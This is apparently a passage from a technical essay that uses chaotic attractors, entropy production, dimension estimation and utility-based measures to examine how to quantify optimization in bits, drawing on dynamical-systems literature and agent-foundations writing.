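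Pesin's formula also explains why the shrinking more than cancels the stretching. Running a system backwards leaves h unchanged but flips the signs of the exponents, so the negative ones become positive. Ruelle applies the inequality to the reversed system and finds that h is at most the total rate of shrinking. For an SRB measure, h equals the total rate of stretching, so volume cannot expand on average. It must contract on average if the measure is singular and has no zero exponents, and the map is slightly smoother than continuously differentiable.

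In maps without an inverse, folding can also lower the entropy. Each step of the tent map doubles every length, which adds 1 bit, and then lays the two halves of the interval on top of each other, which removes 1 bit because we can no longer tell which half a state came from. A uniform cloud stays uniform, so its entropy does not change. The formula with J alone would give a gain of 1 bit per step, so Ruelle adds a separate term for folding.

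He also treats sets that do not attract their surroundings. Suppose a map triples x on the outer thirds of the unit interval, spreading each over the whole interval, and that states in the middle third escape. A third of the remaining states then escape at every step, so surviving one step is worth log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.585 bits, and surviving ten is worth 5.85. In natural logarithms, the rate is the Lyapunov exponent ln 3 minus the entropy h = ln 2, as in Ruelle's general estimate. The survivors lie close to the middle-thirds Cantor set because we selected them, not because the dynamics brought them there.

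### Entropy production in driven systems

Physicists reached the same rate by studying matter kept out of equilibrium, such as a wire carrying a current. Simulations of such matter need a thermostat, a term in the equations that removes heat so that the system settles into a steady state. Holian, Hoover and Posch showed in *Resolution of Loschmidt's paradox* (1987) that the steady-state distribution occupies an attractor of zero volume. Loschmidt's paradox is that the laws of motion work equally well in reverse, while heat flows only one way. The thermostatted equations are also reversible, but they still produce one-way behaviour.

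Reversing every velocity turns the attractor into a mirror image that also has zero volume. On the mirror image every exponent has the opposite sign, so volumes expand and nearby states move away. According to *Reversible mechanics and time's arrow*, we never observe the reversed motion because the mirror image has zero volume and is unstable. Ruelle proves a finite-time version. The states around which volume grows by an average factor of at least e^a per step, over m steps, fill at most a share e^(−ma) of the space, because otherwise their images would not fit. The probability of averaging at least one bit of expansion per step over a hundred steps is therefore at most 2^−100 under a uniform reference. In Yudkowsky's terms, such a run would score at least 100 bits.

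The physical meaning of the contraction rate comes from a short calculation with a model that Rondoni and Cohen, in *Gibbs Entropy and Irreversible Thermodynamics*, describe. An external field pushes N particles, and the thermostat adds a friction term −αp to the equation for each momentum p. It adjusts α so that the total energy stays constant. The friction shrinks each of the 3N momentum directions at the rate α, so volume contracts at the rate 3Nα, apart from smaller terms. The power P that the field supplies must equal the power that the friction removes, which is α · 3N · k_B T, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Therefore

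3Nα = P / (k_B T)

The right-hand side is the rate at which thermodynamics says a device producing heat at the power P creates entropy, in nats.

A resistor that turns one watt into heat at 300 kelvin would therefore gain about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per second. Gilbert and Dorfman note in *Entropy Production* that in weak fields the rate grows with the square of the field strength, so doubling the voltage would quadruple it. A warm resistor is unlikely to be an exceptionally powerful optimizer, which is a strong reason not to read the contraction rate as optimization power.

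The long-run rate does not depend on the choice of coordinates, although the size of a target usually does. Ruelle proved that the average contraction rate equals minus the sum of the Lyapunov exponents for any smooth measure of volume. The momentary rate does depend on how we measure volume. *Nonequilibrium and Irreversibility* (2025) states that contraction and entropy production can differ at any instant by the rate of change of some function of the state, and that this difference averages to zero in a steady state. *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* (2026) likewise equates the two up to a boundary term.

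A steady state can continually give off entropy without changing because, as Ruelle points out, a singular measure has an entropy of −∞, which makes the steady state "a bottomless source of entropy". He adds that this argument is strictly classical. Quantum entropy is never negative, so a quantum system could not supply entropy forever in this way. If physical systems are quantum systems, the linear growth of the count must eventually end, even if the observer's precision is unlimited.

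*Time-Reversal and Entropy* objects that entropy can change in a closed system without any contraction. Costa gives the example of perfume spreading through a sealed room. The motion of the molecules conserves volume in state space, so the contraction rate is zero. The entropy rises only because the cloud of possible states becomes too finely folded for us to resolve. Contraction appears when we describe part of the world and leave out the surroundings that absorb its heat. By this measure, the builders' closed site in Flint's essay would gain no bits if we tracked all its atoms, however many houses were built.

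### Whether only entropy at finite resolution is physical

Pierre Gaspard, and separately Wolfgang Breymann, Tamás Tél and Jürgen Vollmer, criticized the use of a cloud's exact entropy. According to Gilbert and Dorfman, the criticism is that a steadily falling entropy presupposes that we can locate a state with unlimited precision. Gilbert and Dorfman add that the formula for S requires a density, which the steady state does not have. Instead, one can divide the state space into cells and compute the entropy from the share of the distribution in each one. This coarse-grained entropy is finite and stops changing once the system reaches its steady state.

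Gilbert and Dorfman nevertheless obtain a rate from it. One step of the map turns the cells into thinner ones, and the distribution then has detail too fine for the original cells to show. They define the entropy production as the difference between the entropies computed with the original and the thinner cells, which is the information lost by returning to the original cells. As the cells shrink, this difference tends to minus the sum of the Lyapunov exponents, the same number as Ruelle's. In the baker's map, at every step after the fifth, an observer whose cells are 2^−10 wide gains 1.531 bits from the squeezing and loses the same amount to the blur.

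Their main example is a particle that hops to the right with probability s and to the left otherwise. A reversible map in two variables reproduces these hops and contracts volume at the rate

(2s − 1) log₂(s/(1 − s))

The contraction rate is 0 for a fair walk, 0.117 bits per step at s = 0.6 and about 2.5 at s = 0.9. It equals the relative entropy of the hops against the same hops in reverse, so in this example it measures how easily we could tell a film of the particle from the same film run backwards. The particle drifts forever without approaching any particular place.

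Away from the steady state, contraction and entropy production differ. In *Modelling thermostatting, entropy currents and cross effects by dynamical systems*, Vollmer, Tél and Mátyás use a chain of baker's maps to model particles moving along a wire. Over the whole chain, contraction always equals the flow of entropy to the thermostat. Entropy production also includes a contribution from particles evening out along the wire, which disappears only when their density is steady.

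Rondoni and Cohen doubt that a coarse-grained version of this entropy is suitable for describing systems out of equilibrium. They accept that the exact entropy falls at precisely the rate of thermodynamic entropy production. But the exact entropy tends to −∞, which they take as a sign that attempts to identify it with the system's own entropy will probably fail. The *Reply to E.G.D. Cohen, L. Rondoni, Physica A 306 (2002) 117*, which answers a later paper by the same critics, concedes that the coarse-grained formula is not obvious and that heat is hard to identify in a model without work. It defends the formula on the grounds that averages over cells obey the thermodynamic balance equations for electric conduction, heat conduction and viscous flow.

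*Entropy production in nonequilibrium thermodynamics* goes further and suggests that a driven steady state may have no entropy at all, only a rate of producing it, just as a body can absorb or give off heat without containing a definite amount of it. If this is right, a chaotic attractor has no definite total number of bits unless a resolution is given, although the rate is well defined. No side in this dispute rejects the steady-state rate; they disagree about the total.

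### Sensitivities instead of volumes

In 2022 a writer on agent foundations tried a measure of optimization that uses neither volume nor a target set. It applies to a system of interacting variables, some of which, A, we regard as the optimizer. We change an earlier variable n slightly and observe the effect on a later variable m, once with A free to respond and once with A forced to repeat its original course. The measure is

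Op = −ln | (change in m with A free) / (change in m with A fixed) |

If A is a thermostat, n is the room's temperature now and m is its temperature later, then Op is positive because the thermostat's response makes the change smaller. Op would be negative if the response made the change larger.

For the Lorenz system, the writer took x as A, changed the starting value of y, and followed y and z. At ρ = 0.8, where every trajectory approaches the origin, Op was negative although all three variables were decaying to zero. When the starting value of z was changed instead, the two effects had opposite signs for a while, so their ratio was negative and its logarithm was not a real number. The absolute value in the definition avoids this but discards the sign.

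At ρ = 28, Op fluctuated wildly and in most cases drifted towards negative values. Making the initial change ten or a hundred times smaller mostly gave the same results. The writer also tried counting x as part of A for only the first ten units of time, so x was free to respond in both runs afterwards. Op then fell by a limited amount, as it should if A has limited influence.

A short calculation explains the drift. Let u and v be the small differences in y and z. With x forced to repeat its course,

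du/dt = −u − xv
dv/dt = xu − (8/3)v

With x fixed, the terms containing x cancel in the rate of change of u² + v², so the differences shrink at a rate between 1 and 8/3. With x free, they grow at an average rate of 0.906. Op therefore falls by 1.9 to 3.6 nats per unit of time, or about 2.7 to 5.2 bits. At ρ = 0.8, the differences in y near the origin shrink at a rate of 1 with x fixed but only 0.185 with x free, so Op falls by about 0.8 nats per unit of time. The fluctuations are also expected, because the logarithm spikes whenever one of the differences passes through zero.

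The Lorenz system thus gains 19.7 bits per unit of time if we count volume and loses a few if we count sensitivities. The counts differ because small changes quickly line up with the stretching direction, so Op does not capture the strong shrinking across the attractor that dominates the volume. Op also describes one variable's effect on another along a single trajectory, so it gives no size for the attractor. However, it needs no reference measure, and dummy variables do not affect it, whereas adding one that halves at every step raises the volume count by one bit per step.

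## Estimating an attractor's dimension

An error of δ in a dimension changes the bit counts above by δ · log₂(1/ε), so an error of 0.1 changes them by 1 bit at ε = 2^−10 and by 2 bits at ε = 2^−20. We can estimate a dimension from recorded data by counting pairs of states that lie close together, or from the system's equations by computing its Lyapunov exponents.

### Rebuilding a state space from one variable

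Records of real systems rarely contain every variable. An experimenter may have only a temperature or a voltage, measured at regular intervals as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The usual remedy is to treat m measurements, separated by a fixed delay k, as the coordinates of a single state:

(x_n, x_(n−k), ..., x_(n−(m−1)k))

In the Hénon map, y is always 0.3 times the previous value of x, so two successive values of x determine the full state. Floris Takens proved in 1981 that this works much more generally. Deyle and Sugihara explain in *Generalized Theorems for Nonlinear State Space Reconstruction* (2011) that delayed values of one variable can stand in for unmeasured variables. The theorem covers typical systems and typical measured variables, provided that m, the number of delayed values, is more than twice the dimension of the original state space. Estimating an attractor's dimension takes fewer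 delayed values, because m only has to exceed the attractor's box-counting dimension, according to Datseris, Kottlarz and colleagues in *Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021).

The reconstructed attractor has the same dimension D as the original, but the reconstruction does not give us d, the number of variables in the system. We can make m as large as we like, and each extra delay acts like a dummy variable that adds 10 bits to the count at ε = 2^−10. From a record of one variable we can therefore estimate D · log₂(1/ε), the difference in bits between reaching the attractor and reaching a single state. To count the bits for reaching the attractor itself, we also need d.

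### Counting close pairs

The Grassberger–Procaccia algorithm estimates the correlation dimension D2 as follows:

1. Choose m and turn the record into N states.
2. For a distance ε, compute C(ε), the share of all pairs of states that are less than ε apart.
3. Repeat this for many distances and plot log C(ε) against log ε.
4. Find the range of distances over which the plot is a straight line. Its slope is the estimate of D2, because the chance that two visits fall within ε of each other scales as ε^D2.
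5. Repeat the whole procedure with larger m until the slope stops changing.

In 1983 Grassberger and Procaccia estimated D2 at about 1.21 for the Hénon map and 2.05 for the Lorenz system. In the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Chaotic Data*, 4,000 points of the Hénon map give 1.218. These values are slightly below the Kaplan–Yorke values of 1.26 and 2.06, as expected, because D2 is never larger than D1. At ε = 2^−10 the differences are about 0.5 bits for the Hénon map and 0.1 bits for the Lorenz system.

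The slope can approach its limit very slowly. For the logistic map at r = 4, we can calculate the share of close pairs from the natural density. At small distances it is

C(ε) ≈ (4/π²) · ε · (1 + ln(4/ε))

The logarithm lowers the slope to 0.89 at ε = 2^−10 and 0.94 at 2^−20, although D2 is exactly 1. Even with unlimited data, the estimate at ε = 2^−10 would therefore be about 0.1 too low. Sprott and Rowlands proposed correcting for this by adding a logarithmic term to the fit. Datseris and colleagues found that the correction helps with clean data from systems with many variables. With noisy data from a system of three variables, it gave dimensions above 3, which is impossible.

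The same pair counts also measure unpredictability. According to *Grassberger-Procaccia algorithm*, each extra delay multiplies C(ε) by a constant factor, e^(−KΔt), where Δt is the time between measurements and K is a version of the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy. The spacing between the plots for successive values of m therefore gives K.

### Why box-counting is rarely practical

N points can occupy at most N boxes, but they form about N²/2 pairs. At ε = 2^−10 the Lorenz attractor occupies about 1.6 million boxes, so a trajectory with fewer points than that cannot visit them all. Rarely visited boxes, like those in the least-visited columns of the generalized baker's map, take far longer to find.

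The entropy of the box weights is less sensitive to rare boxes than a plain count, but it is also too low when there are too few points. Datseris and colleagues compared this method with pair counting on systems of known dimension, usually with 100,000 points. On noiseless data, pair counting was more accurate and produced a straight line over a wider range of distances. The entropy method underestimated the dimension by more as the number of variables grew.

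The box-based entropy method still has some advantages. For 100,000 points, the entropy curve took about 0.1 seconds to compute and the pair curve about a minute. The entropy method was also more reliable at orders other than 2. For the Hénon map, the order-3 version of the pair method gave two straight stretches with quite different slopes, and the slope at the smaller distances, 0.58, was clearly wrong, for reasons the paper does not explain.

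### Neighbours in time

When a trajectory is recorded at short intervals, most pairs of points separated by small distances lie on the same short stretch of the trajectory. That stretch is a curve, so the slope falls towards 1 at small distances, whatever the attractor's dimension. James Theiler showed in 1986 that these pairs can make even slowly varying random noise appear to have a low dimension. He proposed leaving out all pairs recorded fewer than w steps apart, for some chosen number w.

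Datseris and colleagues calculate how much information one measurement gives about a later one, and set w to the delay at which this information first reaches a minimum. Leaving these pairs out does almost no harm, because each state loses only a few of its many possible partners.

### Noise in the measurements

Measurement noise spreads the states in every direction, so at distances below the noise level the slope rises to m. Datseris and colleagues added noise to a trajectory of the three-variable Rössler equations, whose attractor has a dimension of about 2. When the noise was 5% as large as the signal, most of the plot had a slope of about 3, and only a short stretch at large distances still had the attractor's slope of about 2. Someone who fitted a line to the longest straight part would conclude that the attractor fills the space and that its smallness is 0 bits, when at ε = 2^−10 it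 is about 10 bits.

The bend in the plot also shows the noise level, and therefore the finest scale at which the data can resolve the attractor. The entropy method gives no bend, and its single slope mixes the attractor's dimension with that of the noise.

Noise that acts on the system itself had much less effect. At strengths of up to 10%, it did not noticeably change the estimated dimension, and the plot had no bend. Rounding the data to two decimal places lowered the estimate from pair counting but did not affect the one from boxes.

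### How many points are enough

Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle showed in 1992 that the number of points limits the dimension that pair counting can detect. If the attractor is L wide and has dimension D, the share of pairs closer than ρL is about ρ^D. N points form about N²/2 pairs, so we can expect at least one pair that close only if

N² · ρ^D / 2 ≥ 1

To fit a slope, we need pairs at distances well below L, for example down to a tenth of it. Setting ρ = 0.1 and ignoring the factor of 2 gives

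D ≤ 2 log₁₀ N

An estimate from 1,000 points therefore cannot exceed about 6, and one from 100,000 points cannot exceed about 10. For box-counting, the same argument with N boxes in place of N²/2 pairs gives a limit of log₁₀ N, half as high.

Datseris and colleagues tested the limit on the Lorenz-96 system, a simplified weather model that can have any number of variables. With eight variables its Kaplan–Yorke dimension is 6.91, so at ε = 2^−10 the attractor is worth about 11 bits. From 500 points, pair counting gave a dimension between 5.57 and 5.94, or 21 to 24 bits. From 10,000 points it gave a range of 5.51 to 7.46, which contains the right value but corresponds to anything from about 5 to 25 bits.

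Too few data make a target look smaller than it is, and measurement noise makes it look larger. The bias from too few data grows with the number of variables. With 32 variables, Lorenz-96 has a Kaplan–Yorke dimension of 27.7, and the attractor is worth about 43 bits. A dimension estimated from 100,000 points could not exceed about 23, even if the fit started at a distance of more than a third of the attractor's width. With a dimension of 23, the attractor would appear to be worth 90 bits.

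### The dispute over a climate attractor

*Is there a climatic attractor?* (Nicolis and Nicolis, 1984) applied these methods to the oxygen isotopes in a deep-sea core, which record how much ice there was on Earth over the past million years. As m increased, the estimated dimension levelled off at about 3.1, according to their *Nonlinear dynamic systems in the geosciences* (1991). They reasoned that the estimate keeps rising for a random process and levels off only for a deterministic system with a low-dimensional attractor, so they concluded that long-term climate change follows a chaotic attractor. They also concluded that a model of it needs at least four variables and that it is predictable for about 30,000 years.

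Grassberger's *Do climatic attractors exist?* (1986) found no sign of such an attractor. The main difficulty is that the record is short. At a resolution of about 5,000 years, the past million years provide only 200 values and the past two million only 400. Interpolating between measurements adds points but no information, and the added points are close to their neighbours in time, which is the situation Theiler warned about.

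The Eckmann–Ruelle limit for 200 points is 4.6, which does not rule out an estimate of 3.1. But the limit is lenient, because it requires only a single pair at the smallest distance. *Estimating the dimension of weather and climate attractors* (1993), by Anastasios Tsonis and colleagues, argued for a stricter rule, that a reliable estimate of a dimension x takes about 10^(2 + 0.4x) points. For x = 3.1 this is about 1,700, several times as many as the record contains. Datseris and colleagues consider this rule ambiguous and probably too strict, since it would require about 63,000 points for the eight-variable Lorenz-96 system. They still consider it incorrect to claim that the whole climate system has a dimension of about 3. When they analysed temperatures from the Vostok ice core in Antarctica, the slope changed continuously with distance, and the estimates did not converge as m increased.

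Even if the dimension were 3.1, the record could not support a bit count at a fine resolution. The closest pair among 200 points would typically be about a twenty-fifth of the attractor's width apart. We would need about 65,000 points to expect even one pair within 2^−10 of the width.

Nicolis and Nicolis still gave the figure of 3.1 in 1991, and their reference list does not include Grassberger's reply.

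### A method that finds attractors everywhere

A newer method estimates a separate dimension D for each state from its closest neighbours. The share of other states within a distance ε of a given state scales as ε^D. Suppose we keep only the closest 1% and let ε* be the distance to the furthest of these. If ε now stands for each neighbour's distance, ln(ε*/ε) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/D, so the reciprocal of the average logarithm gives D. Averaging D over all states gives the dimension of the attractor. The method is called extreme value theory because it relies on the statistics of rare close approaches. *Dynamical proxies of North Atlantic predictability and extremes* uses it to assign a dimension to each day's map of air pressure at sea level.

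In tests by Datseris and colleagues, this method was nearly as accurate as pair counting on clean data and less sensitive to measurement noise. It also needs no straight line, so it can work when the data cover only a narrow range of distances. However, it gave a dimension of about 2.5 for the daily movements of a stock market index, which almost certainly have no low-dimensional attractor. Four checks, including whether the estimate levels off as m increases, supported this result. Datseris and colleagues reconstructed the index with m = 6, so at ε = 2^−10 it would appear to reach a target worth 35 bits.

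With pair counting, one can at least see when something is wrong, because the plot is not straight. Datseris and colleagues recommend always looking at the plots, combining estimates from several methods and settings, and expecting no more than one decimal place of accuracy. An estimate correct to one decimal place still leaves an uncertainty of about half a bit either way at ε = 2^−10.

### From the equations

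If we know a system's equations, we can avoid most of these problems by computing the Lyapunov exponents and applying the Kaplan–Yorke formula. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (Engelken, Wolf and Abbott, 2020) describes the standard procedure. We follow a trajectory together with d tiny arrows that start perpendicular to each other, and use the linearized equations to stretch and turn the arrows. The arrows would otherwise all turn towards the fastest-stretching direction, so we periodically make them perpendicular again, one at a time, and record each arrow's length before resetting it to 1. Each exponent is the average logarithm of one arrow's recorded lengths, per unit of time.

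The Kaplan–Yorke formula works in systems with hundreds of variables, but its results still have numerical errors. Datseris and colleagues list a Kaplan–Yorke dimension of 1.9 for the chaotic Rössler system. This must be slightly too low, because a chaotic system in continuous time has a positive exponent and a zero exponent, so the formula always gives more than 2. The error is at least 0.1, which amounts to at least 1 bit at ε = 2^−10.

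The formula can also be hard to apply without the system's equations. *Determining Lyapunov exponents from a time series* (Wolf et al., 1985) showed how to estimate the positive exponents from data. But the formula also needs at least one negative exponent, and recorded data contain little information about those because the trajectory is already on the attractor, so we no longer see it approach.

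### Recurrent neural networks

For systems with very many variables, the only practical way to estimate an attractor's dimension is from the equations. Engelken and colleagues studied networks of N randomly connected units, a standard model of activity in the brain's cortex. Each unit's activity decays with a time constant τ while the other units raise or lower it. A parameter g sets the connection strength. In large networks, activity dies away when g is below 1 and becomes chaotic when g is above 1.

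In a network of size N = 1,000, the attractor's Kaplan–Yorke dimension rises with g, peaks at less than 10% of the state space's 1,000 dimensions, and then falls slightly. The dimension and the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy both grow in proportion to N because the list of Lyapunov exponents keeps the same shape at every network size.

At ε = 2^−10, leaving out the constant, the target's smallness is 10,000 bits for a silent network and more than 9,000 bits for a chaotic one. By this measure, the chaotic activity is confined to a target almost as small as a single state, even though it looks disordered. Both bit counts double when the network doubles in size.

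The average of the exponents is −1/τ for every value of g. A network of 1,000 units therefore loses about 1,440 bits of entropy per time constant, whether its activity decays to zero or is chaotic. Similarly, the Lorenz system contracts volume at the same rate for every ρ.

No one could check these dimensions by counting pairs, because the Eckmann–Ruelle limit implies that detecting a dimension of 100 would take 10^50 points. Neuroscientists often use principal component analysis instead and count the directions that account for most of the variation in the activity. Engelken and colleagues found that this count depends on whether one analyses the units' inputs or their firing rates, although each determines the other. The count can also be higher or lower than the attractor's dimension.

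The Kaplan–Yorke values rely on a conjecture that nobody has proved for these networks. If the partial-dimension argument of Ledrappier and Young applies to them, the values are upper bounds on D1, so the natural measure could provide more bits than these figures imply, but not fewer. Longer time steps in the simulation raised the dimension, and adding a fluctuating input could lower it drastically.

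## Whether the set or the natural measure is the right yardstick

For the generalized baker's map at ε = 2^−10, treating the attractor as a set gives 5 bits, and using its natural measure gives 7.7 bits. We calculated both figures by hand, so better data would not make them agree. They differ only because the natural measure accounts for how often the system visits each state, so we have to decide whether that frequency should matter.

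### The case for the set

The argument for using the set is that a goal divides states into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and the target is the set of acceptable states. The chance of hitting the target by accident then depends only on its share of the reference measure. Similarly, a bullseye is the same size whether a player's darts spread evenly over it or land mostly on its left side.

Using the set as the yardstick works well for the logistic map at r = 4. If every state between 0 and 1 is acceptable, staying in that range is no achievement, so 0 bits is a better answer than the natural measure's 0.35. The set also exists in cases where the natural measure does not or may not. For example, the Hénon map has an attractor at its classical parameters, but nobody has proved that it has a natural measure there.

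However, one system can have several sets with a claim to be the target. Ilyashenko and Negut (2009), in *Invisible parts of attractors*, compare the set common to all the nested images, Milnor's attractor and the statistical attractor. The statistical attractor is the smallest closed set near which almost every trajectory spends all but a vanishing share of its time. In Bowen's eye these are three different sets:

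- If the state space is the eye itself, its images never shrink, so the nested images have the whole eye in common and the target is worth 0 bits.
- Milnor's attractor is the outline, which is worth about 10 bits at ε = 2^−10.
- The statistical attractor consists of the two saddles, which are worth about 19 bits.

All three are sets, so the principle that a target is a set does not choose between them.

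The set also includes states that the system almost never visits, such as the rare columns of the baker's map and the region below the graph in strange nonchaotic attractors. Ilyashenko and Negut proved that such a part can be large and can survive every small change to the rule. They combine a chaotic map of a solid torus with a circle coordinate whose motion depends on the chaotic state. For every n ≥ 100, they find a map whose attractor covers nearly the whole arc from 0 to 1 of the circle, although almost every trajectory spends at most a share 2^−n of its time between 0 and 1/4. The same is true of all maps close enough to it. Neither the maps nor their inverses stretch distances by more than a factor of 100, so extreme distortion is not the cause. At n = 100, an observer would have to follow a trajectory for about 2^100 steps to see that quarter of the attractor. Ilyashenko and Volk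 (2009), in *Cascades of ε-invisibility*, construct further families of this kind and consider frequencies below 2^−1,000,000.

A simple rule with illustrative numbers shows how this can happen. At each step we toss a coin. On heads x → 0.9 + 0.1x, and on tails x → 0.99x. The attractor is the whole interval from 0 to 1, because heads maps the interval onto the part from 0.9 to 1 and tails maps it onto the part from 0 to 0.99, which together cover it. But every head puts x at 0.9 or above, and it then takes at least 128 tails in a row to bring x below 1/4. The system therefore spends at most one step in 2^128 in the lowest quarter of its attractor, and 99.9% of its steps above 0.82. The whole attractor gets 0 bits, while the part above 0.82 gets 2.5 bits.

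If someone had told us in advance that every state from 0 to 1 was acceptable, 0 bits would be right. But we infer an attractor's acceptable states from where the system goes, and this system's behavior gives us no reason to include the lowest quarter of that range.

Inferring a target from behaviour is risky because, as Altair points out in a reply to a comment on *Draft*, one can take whatever trajectory a system followed, rank its states highest, and declare the system a strong optimizer. A short stretch of a Lorenz trajectory is a curve, which scores about 20 bits at ε = 2^−10, against 9.4 for the whole attractor. Flint's requirement of a basin rules out the curve, because other starting states do not lead to it. The attractor and its natural measure both meet the requirement, because nearly every starting state leads to the attractor and produces the same distribution.

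### The case for the natural measure

If the target is whatever the system tends towards, the natural measure is the right yardstick, because it describes what the system does from typical starting states. Farmer and colleagues consider its dimension more important than the fractal dimension because it is computable and "more physically relevant". They also care less about a dimension's exact value than about whether it is near three or near thirty. At ε = 2^−10, a difference of 27 in dimension amounts to 270 bits, whereas the choice between set and measure changes the figure for the baker's map by 2.7 bits. For a network of a thousand units, only the dimension of the measure is practical to compute, using the Lyapunov exponents and the Kaplan–Yorke formula.

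Noise is another reason to prefer the natural measure. Weak noise hardly changes it in hyperbolic systems, whereas normally distributed kicks reduce the number of bits calculated from the set to 0 for any attractor.

The same choice arises when we measure unpredictability. Topological entropy counts every possible record of a trajectory equally, while Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy weights the records by how often they occur. For the baker's map, these are 1 bit and 0.469 bits per step. Farmer presented the information dimension as filling a gap in this scheme, because it relates to the fractal dimension as Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy relates to topological entropy.

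But the argument for the natural measure assumes that an attractor has exactly one. Farmer and colleagues state that they assume this for every attractor they consider. Bowen's eye has no natural measure. Kan's cylinder has two, and typical starting points, which are supposed to determine a single measure, are split evenly between them.

A more basic difficulty is that trajectories can visit some regions more often than others. In the map that Sinai studied, almost every trajectory eventually comes close to every point of the square, yet the relative entropy of the natural measure grows without limit as ε shrinks. If all points of the square are equally acceptable, this system has no target, but using relative entropy to measure how small the target is would give it arbitrarily many bits at fine enough resolution.

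Some of the unevenness may come from the coordinates. Ilyashenko and Negut describe a point that moves round a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step and so visits arcs of equal length equally often. If we relabel the circle so that one tiny arc takes up half of it, the point almost never visits that half. The relative entropy is then about 1 bit against a reference that is uniform in the new labels, although the motion is the same. The count for the set is 0 bits in both labellings.

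A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a ball that rolls down a hill and might get stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one. We could weight the holes in proportion and treat the weights as the system's preferences, but the commenter calls it "a bit circular" to measure a system's optimization against weights taken from its own behaviour. The natural measure also takes its weights from the system's behaviour, so we cannot conclude from it alone that a system prefers the states it visits most.

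### Robustness instead of size

Perhaps we should ask how robustly a system reaches its target instead of how small the target is. Flint puts robustness first in *The ground of optimization*, and by that measure a system with a chaotic target can be as robust as one whose target is a single point. We can push the Lorenz system almost any distance in any direction, and it will still return to its attractor at ρ = 28 or to the origin at ρ = 0.5. The Hénon map is less robust, because a push to (2, 0) sends it to infinity.

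Flint's definition does rule out targets that fill their space. He argues that a bottle cap is not an optimizing system because the set of states it maintains, those with the water inside the bottle, is no smaller than its basin. The torus map and the logistic map at r = 4 fail for the same reason if their basins are the whole torus and the interval from 0 to 1, respectively.

Flint also wonders whether robustness is related to a standard condition on mathematical models, that the solution should change continuously with the starting state. He paraphrases this as the behaviour not being "too chaotic". The Lorenz system meets the condition, because two trajectories that start close enough together stay as close as we like over any fixed time. Chaos limits how long they stay close, but doesn't affect whether they reach the attractor.

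Dummy variables are a problem for robustness too. If the rule resets an extra variable to zero at every step, pushing the system any distance along that variable has no effect, so the number of robust dimensions goes up by one.

*Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations* argues that defining optimization by attractors requires a topology, a notion of which states are near one another. It also suggests that if the dynamics preserve a measure and thoroughly mix the state space, nobody can optimize the state. The torus map is such a system, and the set and the natural measure both give 0 bits for it.

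### Rankings without numbers

Altair's approach in *Draft* keeps Yudkowsky's count but uses only the ranking of states, not how much better one is than another. When all states on the attractor rank equally, this gives the count for the set, and the natural measure does not affect it. Altair also notes that stretching or shrinking the axis on which we lay out the ranked states does not change the result, because the count uses only the probability of the better states. Two people who carry the same reference distribution over into their own coordinates get the same number of bits.

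*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024), an essay from the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that a ranking of states is not enough to compare two systems. We must also decide when to look at them, and the ranking does not determine the time. If a trajectory converges, we can look once it has converged, but then we need a test of convergence. We cannot average over the trajectory because ranks are not quantities. We can only pick out its worst, median or best state, and that choice is also arbitrary.

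If all states of a chaotic target rank equally, the choice of time hardly matters, because every moment after the system comes within ε of the attractor gives the same count. The objection applies when the goal ranks some states on the attractor above others, because a chaotic system then moves up and down the ranking forever. One reply to the essay is that we never need to combine moments, since only the latest state counts, but a system that never settles has no last state.

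The natural measure is useful here. Suppose lower states of the logistic map at r = 4 are better, and the reference is uniform. A state x then gets −log₂ x bits. This number changes at every step, but for almost every start its long-run average is the average under the natural measure, which is 2 bits. States drawn at random from the interval would average 1.44. If higher states are better, the average is also 2 bits, by symmetry. If states closer to the middle are better, it is only 1 bit, less than we would get by chance:

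| What is better | Average for random states | Average along a typical trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Lower x | 1.44 bits | 2 bits |
| Higher x | 1.44 bits | 2 bits |
| Closer to 1/2 | 1.44 bits | 1 bit |
| No preference | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The visits are uneven in the same way in every row. This unevenness helps with some goals, harms others and makes no difference when there is no preference, so the relative entropy of 0.35 bits does not measure success at any of them. Once we know the ranking, we can better measure how well the system does by averaging Yudkowsky's count under the natural measure.

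The essay's other objection concerns chance. One agent reaches the best state half the time and the third best the other half. Another reaches the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best 1% of the time. A ranking of the states isn't enough to determine which agent does better. Yudkowsky's formula gives an answer, but it depends on the reference probabilities. If these are the only four states and they are equally likely, the first agent averages 1.21 bits and the second 0.99. If the reference probabilities are 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, from best to worst, the first averages 1.13 bits and the second 1.31.

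The essay concludes that a ranking becomes useful only when we turn it into numerical rewards, which casts doubt on optimization without numbers. This is a fair criticism of rankings as a theory of choice, but it matters less for measuring the size of a target, which requires a reference measure anyway.

### What measures based on utility report

A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Only relative differences count, so adding a constant to all the numbers, or multiplying them by a positive factor, makes no difference. In *Optimisation Measures* (2023), Matt MacDermott and a co-author look for a measure of optimization based on utilities. It compares the distribution that an action produces with a default distribution. They begin with six conditions on the score:

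1. It varies continuously.
2. It stays the same when we multiply all utilities by a positive factor.
3. It stays the same when we add a constant to all utilities.
4. It is zero when expected utility does not change.
5. It is higher whenever expected utility is higher.
6. For a mixture of two actions, it is the same mixture of their scores.

They prove that any such score is expected utility on some scale where the default is zero. They take this as evidence against a theory of optimization modelled on information theory.

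Yudkowsky's count fails some of the conditions. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that always produces the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and gets 0.58 bits. An action that produces the best or the worst outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of 2 but gets 0.79 bits.

To see what these measures report for a chaotic target, we can return to the cube of 2^30 cells. Cells that the target occupies have utility 1 and the others 0. The default is uniform, and the system always ends up in the target, except in the last row. The figures are calculations from the published formulas:

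| Measure | Fixed point | Lorenz attractor | Attractor that fills the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's count | 30 bits | 9.4 bits | 0 bits |
| Gain in expected utility | almost 1 | 0.9985 | 0 |
| Gain divided by default utility (Altair, 2012) | about 1.1 billion | about 670 | 0 |
| Utility-weighted count | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Garrabrant's measure, if the system misses a smaller target 1% of the time | 6.6 bits | 6.6 bits | 0 bits |

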